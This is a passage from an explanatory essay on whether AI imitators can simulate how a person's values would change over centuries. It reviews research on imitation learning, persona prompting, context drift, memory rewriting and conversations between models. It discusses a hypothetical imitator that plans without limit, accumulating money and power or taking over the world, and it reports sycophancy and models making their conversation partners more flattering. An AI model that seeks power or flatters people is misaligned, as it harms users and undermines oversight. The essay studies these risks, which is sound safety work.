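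Their toy example is a travel agent who relays restaurant requests for three clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, with a client waiting in roughly three out of eight, it asked the agent for help about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

The method doesn't break at age 122, but the imitator would start querying the demonstrator again. The guarantee holds only if $\alpha$ is smaller than the weight that the true model had before any data, and that weight is tiny because a model of a whole person would be far longer than 20 bits. A list long enough for the guarantee would therefore also include programs such as "the same woman until 122, then act otherwise", which keep a millionth of the weight of the program they modify. Many such programs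 would be on the list, each predicting different behavior after 122. Once the woman passed that age, the lowest probability that any listed program gave to an act would be close to zero for almost every act, so the imitator would query the demonstrator about nearly everything.

But the imitator has nobody to ask. The woman whose record ends at 40 may have died. If she is alive and the simulation runs fast, she might be 41 when the imitator is 300, and she could only say what she thinks at 41. If the developer answers in her place, the imitator becomes a copy of the developer. The proof that the questions become rarer assumes that each one gets an answer, since only answers change the weights. Without answers, the imitator would stay as unsure as it was at 122.

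Such an imitator would at least stop when it had no basis for continuing, as it should. The developer would learn where the evidence ended, though that was not the purpose of simulating 260 years. The method is theoretical for now because nobody has found a practical way to approximate it with large neural networks, a limitation Cohen and colleagues acknowledged when they recommended it in 2024.

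### Whether a good imitation is a safe one

Cohen and Hutter, two of the same researchers, think that ordinary imitators probably pose no existential threat, even if they don't ask for help. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would then accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would be very easy to tell apart from a person, but training pushes imitators to make this as hard as possible. So anyone who claims that an advanced imitator would wipe us out has to explain how training could fail so badly.

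If the total variation distance between the lives the imitator would lead and the lives the woman would lead is 0.01, the imitator has at most a 1% chance of committing an act that she would never commit.

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, had earlier given a reason for doubt in a short post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. People plan, so a flexible model that copies human decisions and favours simple explanations will probably learn to plan as well. But it is unlikely to learn exactly the planning process people use, and a slightly different one might be dangerous. A person might plan only so many years ahead, or stop caring about more of something once she has enough of it. The imitator might learn the same planning without these limits, and then have reason to collect money and power indefinitely. Krueger was far from certain how much this matters, noting that small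 mistakes in copying a person might be harmless and that developers could restrict the kinds of model they train to prevent planning.

Cohen and Hutter answer that an AI clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to distinguish human plans from optimal ones. People who agonise for hours over the wording of a paper are still doing nothing like taking over the world to make sure the paper is good. Even if a few human acts happened to be optimal, an imitator would still have to account for all the others. A model in which people act like humans in most situations and like perfect planners in a few would be needlessly complicated. Cohen and Hutter also address the suggestion that the right and wrong explanations may be so similar that a messy system confuses them. They reply that training scores each explanation by how well it fits the data, and that an advanced algorithm will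 make a small correction if it improves the fit.

This is convincing at age forty. The woman saves for her retirement and perhaps for her grandchildren, and doesn't think about the year 2400. At 3% interest, one pound becomes more than two thousand pounds in 260 years, so a planner that looks ahead without limit might save almost everything it earns. Her bank statements show that she doesn't, and a model that predicts such saving will quickly lose its weight.

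The reply is weaker past 122, because no data there can favor the correction. A program that plans like a person up to 122 and without limits afterwards takes extra bits to specify, which lowers its initial odds. Learning more about younger people doesn't lower them further. This follows from the proof step that Cohen and Hutter themselves use in their work with Bengio and Russell. The extra bits may still make such a program very unlikely.

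Another program, no more complicated, plans as far ahead as the woman expects to live. At forty, that is about fifty years, so the program fits her record as well as one with a fixed limit of fifty years does. At three hundred, with centuries ahead of her, it plans for centuries and starts to save accordingly. Krueger's worry would have come true in a sense, since the limit has gone, but the woman might well have done the same. The change is an artifact if her limit came from an inability to care about anything so distant, but not if it came from expecting to die. We can't tell which from the records.

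It is also unclear what "easy to tell apart from a person" means at three hundred. When the woman is forty, we can give a judge one transcript by her and one by her imitator, and ask which is which. No human has lived to three hundred, so at that age there is only the imitator's transcript. For the same reason, the imitator fails immediately if we compare it with every human who has ever lived. The records best support the prediction that a woman of 123 is dead, so the developer has to stop the imitator from making that prediction to run the simulation at that age or beyond.

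We could compare the imitator with a real person by changing whom it is supposed to imitate. If its history has come to read like a story about an immortal woman, we can ask whether it continues the story as a human author would. Cohen and Hutter use a similar idea to answer the worry that an imitator might continue a story about a superintelligence by becoming one. A human author can write that a character takes over the world without knowing how to do it, so an imitation of the author won't be able to do it either. This is reassuring about safety, but a judge who can't tell the imitator's story from a novelist's has learned nothing about how the woman would have changed.

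The remaining comparison is between the imitator and the woman as she would have been at three hundred. This seems meaningful if we specify her body, memory and surroundings, but nobody can carry it out, so nobody can measure the distance between them on which the safety argument relies.

The lack of human examples past age 122 may not matter much for the risk of extinction. We can be fairly confident that a particular woman wouldn't want everyone dead after three centuries of life, even if we don't know what else she would think. Every sensible rule for extending human behaviour past 122 leads to this conclusion, though our confidence then comes from what we believe about people and no longer from any test of the imitator. Sensible rules lead to different conclusions about whether a promise to the dead is still binding, so an imitator could be safe and still be quite wrong about what she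 would think.

### Drifting towards an average

The ideal imitator keeps every program that fits the data and continues each one beyond it. Real neural networks may do something simpler. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to move towards a constant value, whereas networks are commonly believed to behave erratically and overconfidently on unfamiliar inputs. The constant was often close to the single answer that would give the lowest average loss if the network couldn't see its input. For a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object from equal numbers of each, that answer is a 10% probability for each kind.

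The experiments used eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, the researchers trained a second, smaller model to tell it apart from the training data. The better this model told them apart, the closer the first network's predictions usually were to the best constant guess. In the networks they examined more closely, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers. The output then depended mostly on fixed numbers that the network adds at each layer regardless of the input, and these alone produced roughly the best constant guess.

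If an imitator fell back on the best constant guess in this way, its answers for the woman at three hundred would be those of an average person in the data. The invented preference for familiar company rises from 0 at age twenty to 0.6 at eighty. If the rise is steady and the records cover those ages evenly, the best constant guess under squared error is 0.3, the score of a fifty-year-old. An observer might conclude that the woman had grown old and then become middle-aged again, though the imitator would only have stopped using her age.

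The result is a few years old, and the networks were small by present standards. The only ones that read text used DistilBERT, a small language model that classified the reviews and didn't write anything. Kang and colleagues left imitation learning for future work. The best constant guess is also an odd fallback for a model that writes, because it gives each word a probability equal to its frequency in the training text, which would produce a stream of common words like "the" and "of". A language model that stopped imitating the woman but still wrote grammatical sentences would be doing something less extreme, such as falling back on its default character.

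A three-hundred-year history may resemble the data a network was trained on, because each day of it could contain the same kinds of conversation, shopping and bad news as a day in an ordinary life. The history would differ only in length, which a network that processes a few days at a time might never detect.

Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. When they altered images of handwritten digits specifically to fool a network, its predictions moved away from the best constant guess. They also tested networks that estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces. As the photographs became more blurred, the estimates moved towards the best constant guess, as expected, but as the researchers added speckled noise, the estimates kept rising. The researchers suspect the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An imitator could make a similar mistake with signs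 of age in text. If it had learned that people who mention many funerals tend to be old and set in their ways, a history containing 260 years of funerals might make it more set in its ways than any person has ever been.

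## Telling the model it is three hundred years old

Simulating 260 years of a woman's life takes a lot of computing, so a developer in a hurry might instead write "you are three hundred years old" above the question about promises to the dead. The answer might well sound like the result of very long thought.

### What the sentence does

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that we should think of a chatbot as playing a part. If the prompt opens with a description of a speaker, the model is likely to continue with what we would expect that speaker to say. The training data supplies characters from novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews, along with the plots they appear in. Love triangles are common in stories, for example, so a chatbot with a suitable prompt will start to play the rejected lover.

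The model plays a character that fits the conversation so far, without committing to one in advance. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object for a game of twenty questions. The chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones, but it never settles on an object. If the user gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well.

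A stated age of three hundred likewise leaves many characters open. Writing $c$ for a character and $a$ for an answer,

$$p(a \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c p(c \mid \text{prompt})\; p(a \mid c).$$

Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.7 to weary immortals, who say the promise still binds with probability 0.1, and 0.3 to loyal ones, who say so with probability 0.9. The model will answer yes about 34 times in a hundred. That figure depends on how often authors have written each kind of immortal, and has no obvious connection with how many of a hundred real women would say yes.

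The sentence also changes what kind of text the model is continuing. The woman's letters up to the age of forty read as real letters. If the writer then mentions that she is three hundred, the text is almost certainly a story, a joke or a typing error for thirty, because nobody that old has ever written a letter. The developer wanted to know what this woman would think after another 260 years, but a model that predicts text well should treat the next page of a story about a woman that old as the most likely continuation.

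Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing models before the further training that gives a chatbot its default character, and traces of that character can remain when the chatbot plays someone else. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a version of the language model Llama often took on a human persona when a prompt described one. When a user asked it directly, though, it might reply that it was both a large language model and an engineer. When the researchers altered the model's internal signals to push it away from its default character, it denied being a language model and tended towards a mystical persona. A reader could easily mistake a mystical voice for the wisdom of a very old woman.

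### Three-hundred-year-olds in print

Every three-hundred-year-old person in the training data is fictional or legendary. Methuselah lives 969 years in Genesis, but the text includes almost nothing about his thoughts on living that long. Novelists have written more about what such a long life would be like, and their accounts differ.

In *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), Jonathan Swift describes the Struldbruggs, who can't die but go on ageing. By eighty they are peevish, greedy and incapable of friendship, and they feel no affection for descendants beyond their grandchildren. After two centuries, the language has changed so much that they can hardly talk to anyone.

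The immortals in Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Immortal" (1947) have become indifferent. They reason that in infinite time everything happens to everyone, so no act deserves praise or pity. When one of them fell into a quarry, the others took seventy years to throw him a rope.

In Anne Rice's *Interview with the Vampire* (1976), vampires keep young bodies, but one who is about four hundred explains that few of them survive for long, because the world changes and they want everything to stay as it was when they became immortal. The narrator, after about two hundred years, is mostly numb.

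Hob Gadling, in Neil Gaiman's comic *The Sandman*, is a medieval Englishman who decides not to die and meets the same stranger in a tavern every hundred years. By 1689 he is over three hundred years old and a beggar. He has lost his wife and son and has hated the past eighty years, but he wants to go on living.

The four authors each made different assumptions about the immortal's body and surroundings to suit the story. A prompt that gives only an age leaves the model to fill in the rest, probably from whichever kind of immortal is most common in print. Weary immortals may be common because a granted wish that turns out badly makes a good plot, while a contented immortal gives an author little to write about. Even Elina Makropulos, over whom Williams and Fischer disagree, had to be tired of life for Čapek's play to end as it does. So if the imitator is told it is three hundred and answers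 wearily, it may only be repeating a plot, and a cheerful answer could likewise be borrowed from Hob Gadling.

### Stated ages within the human range

No one has lived to three hundred, so when we tell a model it is that old, we have no human answers to compare with its own. But we can tell a model it is sixty and compare its answers with those of sixty-year-olds.

*Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes data on how well 1,667 adults could tell photographs of faces from AI-generated ones. People in their twenties were right 88.5% of the time and people in their sixties 65.9%. In a small pilot, the researchers asked four models to judge 60 of the pictures as a typical participant in their twenties or sixties would. Neither instruction changed any model's accuracy by more than 3.8 percentage points.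 GPT-5.5 did slightly better as someone in their sixties (90.0%) than as someone in their twenties (87.5%). That difference is only one or two pictures out of 60, so this reversal of the human pattern could easily be chance, but a drop as large as the human one would have been hard to miss.

This test measured perception, not values. A 30-year-old actor who plays a man of 65 doesn't lose his eyesight, and a model that ignores a stated age when it looks at faces might still consider it when asked about family or death.

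Models responded more strongly to a stated age when Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026) asked them about feelings in *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. Seventeen models rated how pleasant 900 photographs were on a seven-point scale, once with no stated age and once each as a young, middle-aged and older adult. The researchers compared these ratings with ratings of the same photographs by people aged 18 to 74.

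When given no age, the models matched people's average ratings well, with a median correlation of 0.89. When answering as older adults, 16 of the 17 models gave lower ratings than when answering as young adults. But older people's ratings were slightly higher than young people's, by 0.11 points, though that difference could be chance.

Ridoy and colleagues also checked whether the models reproduced people's age differences for individual pictures, some of which older people like more, or less, than younger people do. After removing the effect of a picture's general pleasantness, they correlated the age effect in each model with the age effect in people. The correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.09, far below the roughly 0.6 that even a perfect model would reach given the noise in the human data. The mismatch was greatest for 54 pictures, mostly of nudity or erotic scenes, that people generally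 found pleasant. On average, the models rated these 0.85 points lower when answering as older adults than as young ones, while older people rated them 0.44 points higher than young people did. Only 25 of the people who rated pleasantness were sixty or older, so the size of the human difference is uncertain.

The models seem to have relied on a stereotype of old age. They used words about memory in 3.7% of their descriptions when prompted to speak as young adults, and in 31.8% when prompted to speak as older adults. Words about vulnerability roughly doubled, from 11.0% to 21.4%. A prompt that described the speaker as retired, without giving an age, had much the same effect.

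The models also matched one another far more closely than they matched people. The average correlation between two models' age effects was 0.43, but the correlation between the models' combined age effect and the human one was only 0.05. So if a developer told five models that they were three hundred years old and all gave weary answers, their agreement would be weak evidence about people, because the models were probably trained on many of the same books.

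Larger models may respond more strongly to a persona without matching people any better. Within one model family, the drop in ratings grew from 0.02 points at 8 billion parameters to 0.23 at 235 billion, but the match with people did not clearly improve. Similarly, in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that when smaller language models answered survey questions, choosing the model that responded more strongly to a persona could make the fit with real people worse. Rescaling the models' probabilities removed most of this misfit, but not the errors in how the models ordered groups of people.

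The wording of the prompt also mattered. In all six pairs of models that Zhou and colleagues tested this way, a pattern of persona effects learned from one wording predicted the effects of another wording less well than a pattern relearned for the new wording. "You are three hundred years old" and "you were born three hundred years ago" might therefore lead a model to imitate two different women.

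Ridoy and colleagues tried to correct the stereotypes. Telling a model not to rely on them didn't help, but showing it how older and younger people had rated other pictures raised the share of its age effects that went in the right direction from 51% to 83%. On pictures held back for a final test, however, a simple rule based only on a picture's general pleasantness got the direction right 94% of the time, compared with 85% for the best of these methods. A developer simulating a three-hundred-year-old also has no ratings from people that age to show the model.

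### Simulated personality at different ages

Other researchers have had models invent populations and then checked whether personality varies with age as it does in people. In *Agentic Society* (Bai, Sun and Yin, 2024), the language model GLM-4 expanded census entries into about 60 personas and answered a 120-item personality questionnaire as each of them. The researchers compared each age group's average scores with those from a British survey and a German one. GLM-4's curve for extraversion was about 5 points from the human curves, and its curves for the other four traits were 25 to 42 points away. The two human surveys differed from each other by less than 2 points on every trait.

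These distances mostly reflect the level of the scores, not how they change with age. GLM-4's personas scored around 92 for agreeableness at every age, while people scored around 50. The human scores also look adjusted to average about 50, which would mean the two sets aren't on the same scale. For an imitator, the change with age matters more, because an error that is the same at every age doesn't add to drift. The published averages change as follows from people in their twenties to people in their sixties:

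| Trait | British survey | German survey | GLM-4 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −4.6 | −2.7 | −11.8 |
| Agreeableness | +1.0 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Conscientiousness | +1.4 | +3.1 | +1.1 |
| Neuroticism | −2.2 | +1.5 | +8.4 |
| Openness | −4.8 | −2.0 | −13.7 |

By this measure, extraversion is no longer a good match, because it falls at least two and a half times as far in the personas as in people. Agreeableness, which was among the worst traits by distance, changes by about the right amount. These results are uncertain, since 60 personas leave only about ten in each age group and the difference in scales could also affect the changes. But exaggerated ageing would be a serious fault in a model that has to extrapolate. For example, the personas' openness would reach zero at about age 106 if it kept falling at the same rate.

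A year later, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, tried to bring the curves closer to the human ones by improving the persona descriptions. They used a different model, DeepSeek-V3, and 600 personas for each method. The distance in the table combines all five traits.

| Source of the personas | Distance from human curves |
|---|---|
| Census entries that the model expanded | 70.25 |
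| The same, with an instruction not to seem perfect | 63.45 |
| Characters the model wrote as a novelist would | 51.21 |
| Characters from human-written literature | 23.75 |

Bai and colleagues conclude that more detailed and realistic profiles bring a simulated population closer to a real one. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes a version of this idea as a central but rarely stated assumption of persona research. The four methods only partly support it, because they differ in more than detail. The second used the same profiles as the first and changed only the instructions. Extraversion also didn't improve at every step, as its distance rose from 21 to 24 and then 31 before falling to 14 with the literary characters.

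As in the earlier study, a smaller distance doesn't necessarily mean more accurate ageing. The invented personas were far too agreeable and conscientious, so a population that included some villains would be closer to the human average even if its members aged in the wrong way. However, Bai and colleagues report that the literary characters' curves were also shaped more like human ones.

### What novelists might know

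An obvious objection is that fiction contains real knowledge about people, and the result for literary characters is the best evidence here for it. Swift was 58 when he published his account of the Struldbruggs, and he must have known plenty of peevish old men. A novelist who has watched three generations of a family may understand more about how loss and habit change a person than any questionnaire can show. If so, a model that draws on novels when told it is three hundred years old could be using the best available theory of what centuries would do to a person.

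But a novelist who writes about a woman of sixty has met women of that age, and no novelist has met anyone aged three hundred. To show that fiction can be right about ages nobody has reached, we would need cases in which authors described an experience that people had only later. We could, for instance, compare stories about long space journeys written before there were astronauts with what astronauts later reported. We would have to choose the stories without knowing which ones came true, or we would pick too many of the famous successes. Even if authors did well on average, Borges and Gaiman disagree about what a very long life is like, and somebody would still have to choose between them.

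In 2006 the psychologist Heather Lacey and two colleagues found that younger and older adults both expected happiness to decline with age, although the older adults in their sample reported being happier than the younger ones. If people are wrong about ageing even when they can ask their grandparents, stories that extend the same expectations by two centuries may be wrong too.

### From sixty to three hundred

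Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives a model a stated age above 122 and then measures its values. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) includes Gandalf, Saruman and the Doctor from *Doctor Who*, all far older than that, among its thirty personas. But its questions test which statements a character believes, such as whether C-3PO believes that the Force binds the galaxy together.

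We therefore have to rely on tests at ordinary ages, which can lower our confidence in a model told it is three hundred more than they can raise it. A model might pass a test at age sixty because it has learned how people change, or because it has read a lot by people of sixty. Only the first would help at three hundred. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a model has learned how people change. If it has, it passes at sixty with probability 0.9, and if it hasn't, it still passes with probability 0.7. A pass then raises our 30% only to about 36%, while a failure lowers it to about 13%. These numbers are invented, but a failure will shift our estimate more than a pass whenever a model could easily pass without having learned how people change.

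A failure at sixty doesn't prove that a model will fail at three hundred either. Some of the models' errors came from stereotypes about retired people, and a woman of three hundred with a young body and centuries ahead of her is not much like them. Different stereotypes would apply to her, and they might do less damage or more. A developer could at least test how much the stated age matters by changing it and keeping the rest of her history the same.

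Models imitate somebody better when told how that person has changed. In *ARCANE*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six models play characters from novels at particular points in the story. For example, Harry Potter should refuse to help a former bully early in the series but agree to do so later. One version of the prompt gave only the character's name and the chapter, much like giving a woman's name and age. Other versions added summaries or passages from the book, and another described how the character's values and relationships had developed so far. This last version worked best for every model, by 2.2 to 8.4 points out of 100 over the next best kind of prompt, and its advantage grew in situations far from anything in the book. Another language model scored the responses against answers that a language model had also written, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

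The researchers could describe Harry's development because J. K. Rowling had written it. The developer has an account of the woman's life only up to age forty. Someone or something would have to invent the other 260 years, including how they changed her, and those changes are what the developer was hoping to learn about.

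## Running the model forward on its own output

In an accumulated run, the imitator could generate the missing 260 years, so nobody has to decide in advance what a very old woman is like. But most of her history is then text the model wrote, or a memory system's notes on that text, and this can change her in ways unrelated to what she has lived through.

### Seven words a day

In 2007 the psychologist Matthias Mehl and colleagues reported that the university students they had recorded spoke about 16,000 words a day. At that rate, a person would speak about 1.75 billion words in three hundred years. A language model's *context window* is the amount of text it can process at once. A window of a million tokens, which several leading models offer, holds roughly 750,000 words of English, or 47 days of that person's speech. All three hundred years would fill more than 2,300 such windows, not counting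 what the person heard, read and thought.

One context window, divided evenly over her life, has room for just under seven words a day. "Quarrelled with her sister about their mother" fills a day's space, leaving no room to record that they made up by the evening. The software would have to keep almost all of her life as summaries, stored notes or changes to the weights. People forget most of their lives too, but if the software loses different things than she would have forgotten, those losses partly determine who she becomes.

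In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026), simulated people hold a series of conversations about social questions. After each conversation, a language model writes a record for each participant, covering the topic, the course of the discussion, their decisions and any change of position. It also estimates the short-term and long-term effects on their values. All later conversations start from these records. If the model tends to write that people grow more tolerant after every argument, the records will describe the participants as more tolerant, and they will probably act accordingly.

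Even the labels in a transcript can matter. When two models talk to each other, one may gradually adopt the other's language and opinions, which researchers call *echoing*. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) suspected that models lose track of who said what, because the same sentence is "mine" for one speaker and "yours" for the other. They stored each remark with its speaker's name and, before each model replied, relabelled the transcript from that model's point of view.

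To test this, they ran three conversations of at most 20 remarks each for each of 50 personas. They asked each persona about its concerns, emotions and motivations before and during the conversation, and measured how far the meaning of its answers had shifted. Relabelling reduced the shift for all three models. The largest reduction, three quarters of a standard deviation, was in GPT-4o-mini's answers about emotions. People who checked the conversations found no echoing left. Relabelling doesn't change anyone's words, so at least part of the drift in the ordinary set-up came from how the remarks were labelled.

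### Fading instructions

Language models compute each new token from a weighted mixture of earlier tokens, a process called *attention*. The weights at each step add up to one, so everything in the history competes for a share. Suppose a description of the woman is $m$ tokens long, and each of those tokens gets $k$ times the weight of an ordinary one. After $n$ tokens of other text, the description's share is

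$$\frac{km}{km + n}.$$

If $m$ is 200 and $k$ is 20, the description gets 80% of the attention after 1,000 tokens, 10% after 36,000 and 0.4% after a million. Real models apply attention many times and can learn to give an instruction more weight as the text grows, so none follows this formula exactly. But a description at the top of a long history may well lose influence in roughly this way.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found significant departures from instructions within eight rounds of conversation. It lists fading attention and *sycophancy* as suspected causes. Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with people and please them, which models pick up in training and which could pull them away from any disagreeable persona.

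In their own experiment, four models played students with moderate or strong ADHD symptoms telling a friend about their day at school, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Periodically repeating the full persona description lowered the rate of drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder lowered it by 22–27%. These modest effects are only weak evidence against the attention explanation, because each reminder was visible for only one reply, and on the fixed schedule only three of the persona's fourteen replies had one.

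A more specific correction worked much better. Another model compared the student's recent behaviour with the start of the conversation on 18 symptoms and wrote a few sentences about what to adjust. This lowered the rate of drift by 87%, though none of the methods eliminated it. However, Leins and colleagues measured drift on the same 18 symptoms, which favours a method that corrects those symptoms.

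An imitator whose weights encode the woman doesn't depend on a description of her at the start of its input. But if the weights are frozen and the history and notes lose influence, the imitation may go back to behaving as she did at forty. To an observer, her values would seem to have survived 260 simulated years, though the model was hardly using the record of those years.

### When the default character slips

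When a model's persona fades, the model often falls back on its default character, but it can drift from that character too. *The Assistant Axis* measured this drift in three open-weight models. The researchers recorded each model's internal signals while it answered as itself and while it played many roles. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the default character to get a direction. A reply's position along that direction shows how close the model is to its default character.

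Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four kinds of subject. The models being tested stayed near their default character in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it when the user was working through emotional problems or wanted to discuss the nature and self-awareness of AI.

A simulated life contains far more bereavement and heartache than coding, so it should move a model often, but these shifts may not build up. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, so a model's position seems to depend mostly on what somebody has just said to it. A model that strays during a conversation about a funeral might return when a neighbour asks how to fix a tap, and a temporary change like this is not value drift. The evidence isn't conclusive, because what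 the user says also depends on the conversation so far.

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for a build-up over much longer runs. It used records of coding agents, language models that work on software for hours and take thousands of small steps. The main record has 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. At twelve points along it, the researchers copied the history, asked the agent an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the rest of the session.

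A chatbot asked this in a fresh conversation often says it has no preferences. After part of the coding session, one chose Python. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how much they sounded like the trained assistant. For 17 of the 23 models, answers given after the real session scored at least 0.3 points lower than answers given after meaningless filler text of the same length.

The gap did not grow as the sessions went on. In a larger set of 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checks and shrank slightly afterwards. Shuffled text and text from an unrelated session had a similar effect, so the models were apparently responding to the kind of text rather than to a particular session's history.

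When a coding session gets too long for the context window, the software *compacts* it by replacing older text with a summary. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 points. A developer therefore can't count on summaries to undo a change of character, though these summaries didn't worsen it either.

This is limited evidence about the woman, partly because the size of the gap depends on which model does the scoring. Over the 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 points, but a panel of five judges disagreed even about whether the average was above or below zero. The 23 models were also reading a session that Claude had produced, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when each model continues its own output. Finally, a chatbot that admits to liking Python has become more like a person, which would be an unusual way for an imitation of a person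 to fail.

Newer models differ widely. When Ding and colleagues extended the tests in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 points, while GPT-6 had almost none.

### Copying itself

Copying what is already on the page usually lowers the training loss, because people repeat themselves. A woman who has called her neighbour "that old goat" twice in a letter will probably do it again. During training a person wrote the earlier text, but in an accumulated run the model wrote it, so anything it did by accident looks like evidence of what the woman is like.

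Suppose her record contains ten occasions when she had to choose between her family and strangers, and she chose her family on eight of them. Her imitator chooses family with a probability equal to the share of family choices in the history so far, including its own choices. Mathematicians call this process *Pólya's urn*. Averaged over many runs, the share stays at 80%, so a developer who looked only at the average would find no drift. But each run settles at its own level, which depends heavily on its first few choices. In about 7% of runs, the imitator ends up choosing family less than 60% of the time, and in 2% it chooses strangers more often than not. If the woman has a steady tendency to choose her family 80% of the time, every run should have settled at 80%.

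The result is more extreme if the model makes the more common choice at a higher rate than in the behavior it copies. Almost every run then ends with the model making the same choice every time.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) observed something similar in simple games that lasted 100 steps. In one, the model harvested a resource that grows back. In another, it had to keep a quantity near a target while random events pushed it up and down. At each step, the model received the rules, its past actions and their rewards. In many runs, it did well for tens of steps and then began repeating actions needlessly or taking larger and larger amounts, although the context window was far from full. One model let the resource grow to its maximum and then harvested too little of it, often in a repeating pattern that the game didn't require.

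The researchers suspect that the ever-larger amounts may also be self-imitation, with the model copying its own habit of taking a bit more than last time. They found these patterns by reading the logs, and they tested only Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models that are now old. So the study shows that self-imitation can take over a model's behavior, but not how often this happens in current models.

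A woman who has taken the same walk for thirty years takes it partly because she always has, so a model that never formed habits would imitate her poorly. The model's tendency to copy its own past behavior is an artifact only to the extent that it is stronger than hers, or makes the model keep repeating things she would have done once and forgotten.

### Rewriting the notes

A memory system that condenses old notes to make room for new ones will rewrite a note about the woman's youth many times. Each time, the model reads the old version, works out what it probably means and writes a new version. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) models language change as a similar chain, in which each learner learns a language from examples that the previous learner produced.

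Each learner starts with a *prior*, which gives the probability of every possible language before the learner has heard anything. After hearing examples $d$, the learner works out $p(h \mid d)$, the updated probability of each language $h$, and draws a language at random with those probabilities. It then produces examples for the next learner. If one learner has language $j$, the probability that the next one ends up with language $i$ is

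$$\sum_d p(i \mid d)\, p(d \mid j).$$

Now suppose the first learner's language is drawn from the prior. The probability that the second learner has language $i$ is then

$$\sum_j p(j) \sum_d p(i \mid d)\, p(d \mid j) = \sum_d p(i \mid d)\, p(d) = p(i),$$

which is the prior again. The prior therefore reproduces itself. Under fairly general conditions, a chain that starts from any other point also moves towards it, so in the end the languages people speak depend only on what learners were inclined to expect, and the first speaker's language makes no difference. The shorter paper *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* had already presented this result.

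Suppose the woman believes at forty that a promise to the dead still binds, and the model's prior gives a person only a 30% chance of believing this. Once a year, the memory system rewrites its notes, which have either an 80% or a 99% chance of correctly indicating the view the previous version settled on. The table gives the probability that the model still attributes this belief to her after a given number of rewrites.

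| Times rewritten | Notes right 80% of the time | Notes right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 260 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Better notes delay the change but don't prevent it. Even if they are right 99% of the time, by the time she is ninety the model has lost almost all trace of what she once thought, though nothing in her life gave her a reason to change her mind. The result resembles the reversion to an average guess that Kang and colleagues found for unfamiliar inputs, but here repetition causes it, even when the inputs are ordinary.

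The result assumes, among other things, that all the learners have the same prior, which suits a model with frozen weights quite well, and that each learner draws a language at random according to its probability. Learners who always pick the most probable language can exaggerate the prior instead of reproducing it, and operators often set language models to favour their most probable outputs.

The theory also requires each learner to learn only from the one before. A developer can break the chain by keeping the woman's original letters and showing them to the model at every rewrite. This would protect her view about promises from the memory system, but it would also keep reminding her, at 290, of what she thought at forty. The theory also assumes that languages don't depend on what happens in the world. When other researchers dropped that assumption, both events and the prior affected where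 the chain ended up. Similarly, if a simulated life has real content, both that content and the model's expectations should affect the woman's views.

### What models turn into when they talk to each other

If language models also play the woman's neighbours, they will contribute habits of their own. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They turned each reply into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, and subtracted the average for the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations started in much the same place for every model, then moved towards a region characteristic of that model. Conversations without assigned sides moved to similar regions, and selected debates ended in comparable places when repeated.

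Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like. They support this with a score that divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's replies. Every model scored above one, but this is weak evidence. The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the squared distance between their centres plus the spreads of both sets, so the score exceeds one even if the sets overlap completely. Two identical sets would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The repeated debates and the plotted paths are better evidence that the regions exist.

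When different models debated each other, they ended up 23.6% closer together on average than when each debated itself. The figure varied from 68% for two small OpenAI models to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Claude Haiku moved on average 27% of the way towards its partner's usual region, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. Claude Haiku tends to comment on the conversation itself, and its partners started to do the same. Some other models made their partners more flattering.

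So which model plays the woman's best friend could affect what she is like after sixty years of friendship. A real woman might also pick up her friend's flattery. The drift is an artifact to the extent that the imitator picks up more flattery than she would, or picks it up faster, within twenty remarks.

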